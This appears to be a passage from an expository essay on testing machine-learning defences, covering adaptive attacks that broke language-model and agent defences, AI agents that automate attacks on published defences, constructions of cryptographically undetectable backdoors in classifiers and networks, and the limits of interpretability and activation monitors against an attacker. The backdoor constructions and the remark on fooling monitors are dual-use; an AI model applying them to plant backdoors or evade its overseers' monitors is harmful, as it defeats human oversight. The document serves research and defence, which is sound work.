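The standard tools can fail as well. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that many robustness tests used unverified attack code, mismatched models or unequal amounts of computation. They built AttackBench to rank attack programs under the same conditions. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a newer problem, with defences that add "dummy" classes to the network. An ordinary attack is designed to make any other class score higher than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. The attack then stops without defeating the defence, so even AutoAttack overestimates the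 robustness of such defences.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works, and they count for more when many skilled people have tried for years. Adversarial training has survived such testing, though stronger attacks have lowered its scores. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large systems.

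### Why language models are harder to test

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, some automated and some by people, fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. Most such defences had been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks not adapted to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences for AI agents almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded against four of them.

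Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than for image classifiers. A wrong class is easy to recognise, but an attack on a language model usually counts as successful if the model produces something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Language models also have no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget, since they should refuse to help with a serious crime however someone words the request. Without a budget, testers can't easily compare two attacks or say what a defence should withstand.

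Searching for the worst input is also harder with text, because text consists of separate symbols and an attacker can't change it by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people still found better attacks than automated methods did.

Measuring the result adds another source of error. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score by blocking exactly the answers the judge would flag. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

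In the same paper, Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers may finally be studying real security after years of working on simplified problems. Another is that preventing a few forbidden outputs might be easier than classifying every image correctly. They answer that someone can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see this as progress against typical attacks, not the worst ones. They advise studying narrower, precisely defined problems alongside the real ones.

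A linear spam filter has none of these difficulties. An attack succeeds if the score falls below the threshold, and the weights show which words lower the score most.

### Using AI agents to test defences

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed careful study. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of image defences from published research and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. An agent received a defence's code and had to alter 1,000 images. It succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

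Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code but broke only 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running in a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most failures to obtain gradients came from operations with no ordinary gradient, and the agent never managed to fix a gradient that pointed the wrong way. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

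The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and those models are now far behind the best. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents could also invent better attack methods. The agents had a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models and a fixed amount of computation for each trial. They proposed a new method, wrote the code, measured the result and tried again, with no person involved. Their best method beat every attack in the library. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

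Agents have therefore made a serious attack much easier to attempt, and Tramèr's claim no longer holds in its strong form. A defence that survives thousands of different automated attacks has passed a harder test than one that survives an afternoon of its designer's attempts. But attackers can use the same agents, and no amount of searching can prove that no successful attack remains. A linear classifier doesn't require this search, because one pass through its weights gives the best possible attack.

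### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far, the tester has looked for weaknesses that arose by accident. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a trainer who plants one on purpose. For example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor and sells customers advice on how to change a few minor details so that the bank approves their loan. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but these will almost never contain a change that triggers the backdoor.

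Their first construction works with any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that changes the answer whenever it finds a valid signature hidden in the input. Without the key, no efficient (polynomial-time) method can find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as does most of cryptography. However, someone who examined the model's code might notice the extra component.

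The second construction withstands even a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which turns an input x into many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where the numbers in g and b are random. An ordinary linear classifier then makes its decision from these features. A dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, except when drawing the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret change k and draws each g so that g · k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn. A feature of 0.81 becomes about −0.81, and so on for all the others, so the total changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The change k is small and affects only a few of the input values.

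Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on the difficulty of such problems. A similar construction works for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means detecting slight extra variation in the data along a direction that involves only a few coordinates.

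These models are very simple. The first is a linear classifier preceded by a single layer of cosines that training doesn't adjust. Without the cosines, the backdoor could not be hidden, because a linear classifier's weights show the effect of every small change to the input.

The result also limits what verification can achieve. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. A dishonest trainer could use a backdoored version of the method to produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from an honestly trained one, even though it had an adversarial example near every input. A complete verifier could still expose it, but not in polynomial time.

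### How far the backdoor results reach

The lattice construction has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover k by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that outsiders without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those made with it. The model is so easy to fool that the key gives its owner no real advantage, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

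In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with standard scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the altered models and clean ones.

Later constructions cover more realistic networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. It proves that no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from a harmless copy of the original with random noise added to some of its weights. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

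Bogdanov and colleagues removed the restriction to efficient tests. In their construction, the altered and honest networks have almost the same statistical distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random, fixed and much narrower than the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The key here instead lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

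All these constructions require control over the model's weights or random numbers. An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is in a weaker position, because a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor, as Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the attacker's examples were enough for the model to learn the rule, the defender can learn it by running the same training on an equal number of labelled examples. But the defender must first obtain examples that contain the trigger, and an attacker can make them rare.

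An owner can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, much as randomised smoothing does, cancels any backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input. This fails if the trainer anticipates the noise and uses larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors using only the model's answers. The guarantees hold only when the correct labels follow a suitable pattern, so they don't apply to every task.

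### Looking inside the model

If testing a model's behaviour isn't enough, a tester might examine how it reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to do this by working out what the parts of a network do. Methods that worked on very small models have often disappointed on real ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams produced different maps of the same language model, and a feature that seemed to stand for "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion.

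Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his group at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely and now works on problems where it can measure whether a method helps. He draws on work at Anthropic on whether a Claude Sonnet model can detect that it is being tested, in which simple adjustments to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

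Others are more hopeful. In a preliminary 2026 audit, the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses it examined in one language model, Qwen3-32B, had one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the result important but thinks some of the reaction was overblown.

Even if the estimate is right, knowing what a neuron usually does isn't enough to rule out attacks. An attacker looks for unusual inputs, and many slight side effects can add up, as they did in Gorton and Lewis's small models. Monitors of a model's internal activity are also classifiers, so an attacker can try to fool the monitor and the model together. Rando and colleagues note that similar detectors for altered images eventually failed against newer attacks. Where the proofs about backdoors apply, no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal a backdoor, however good interpretability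 becomes.

Inspection is enough for a linear classifier because we don't have to understand the model to inspect it. Karpathy's photograph classifier has millions of weights, and we can work out the smallest change that would fool it without knowing what any of them means.
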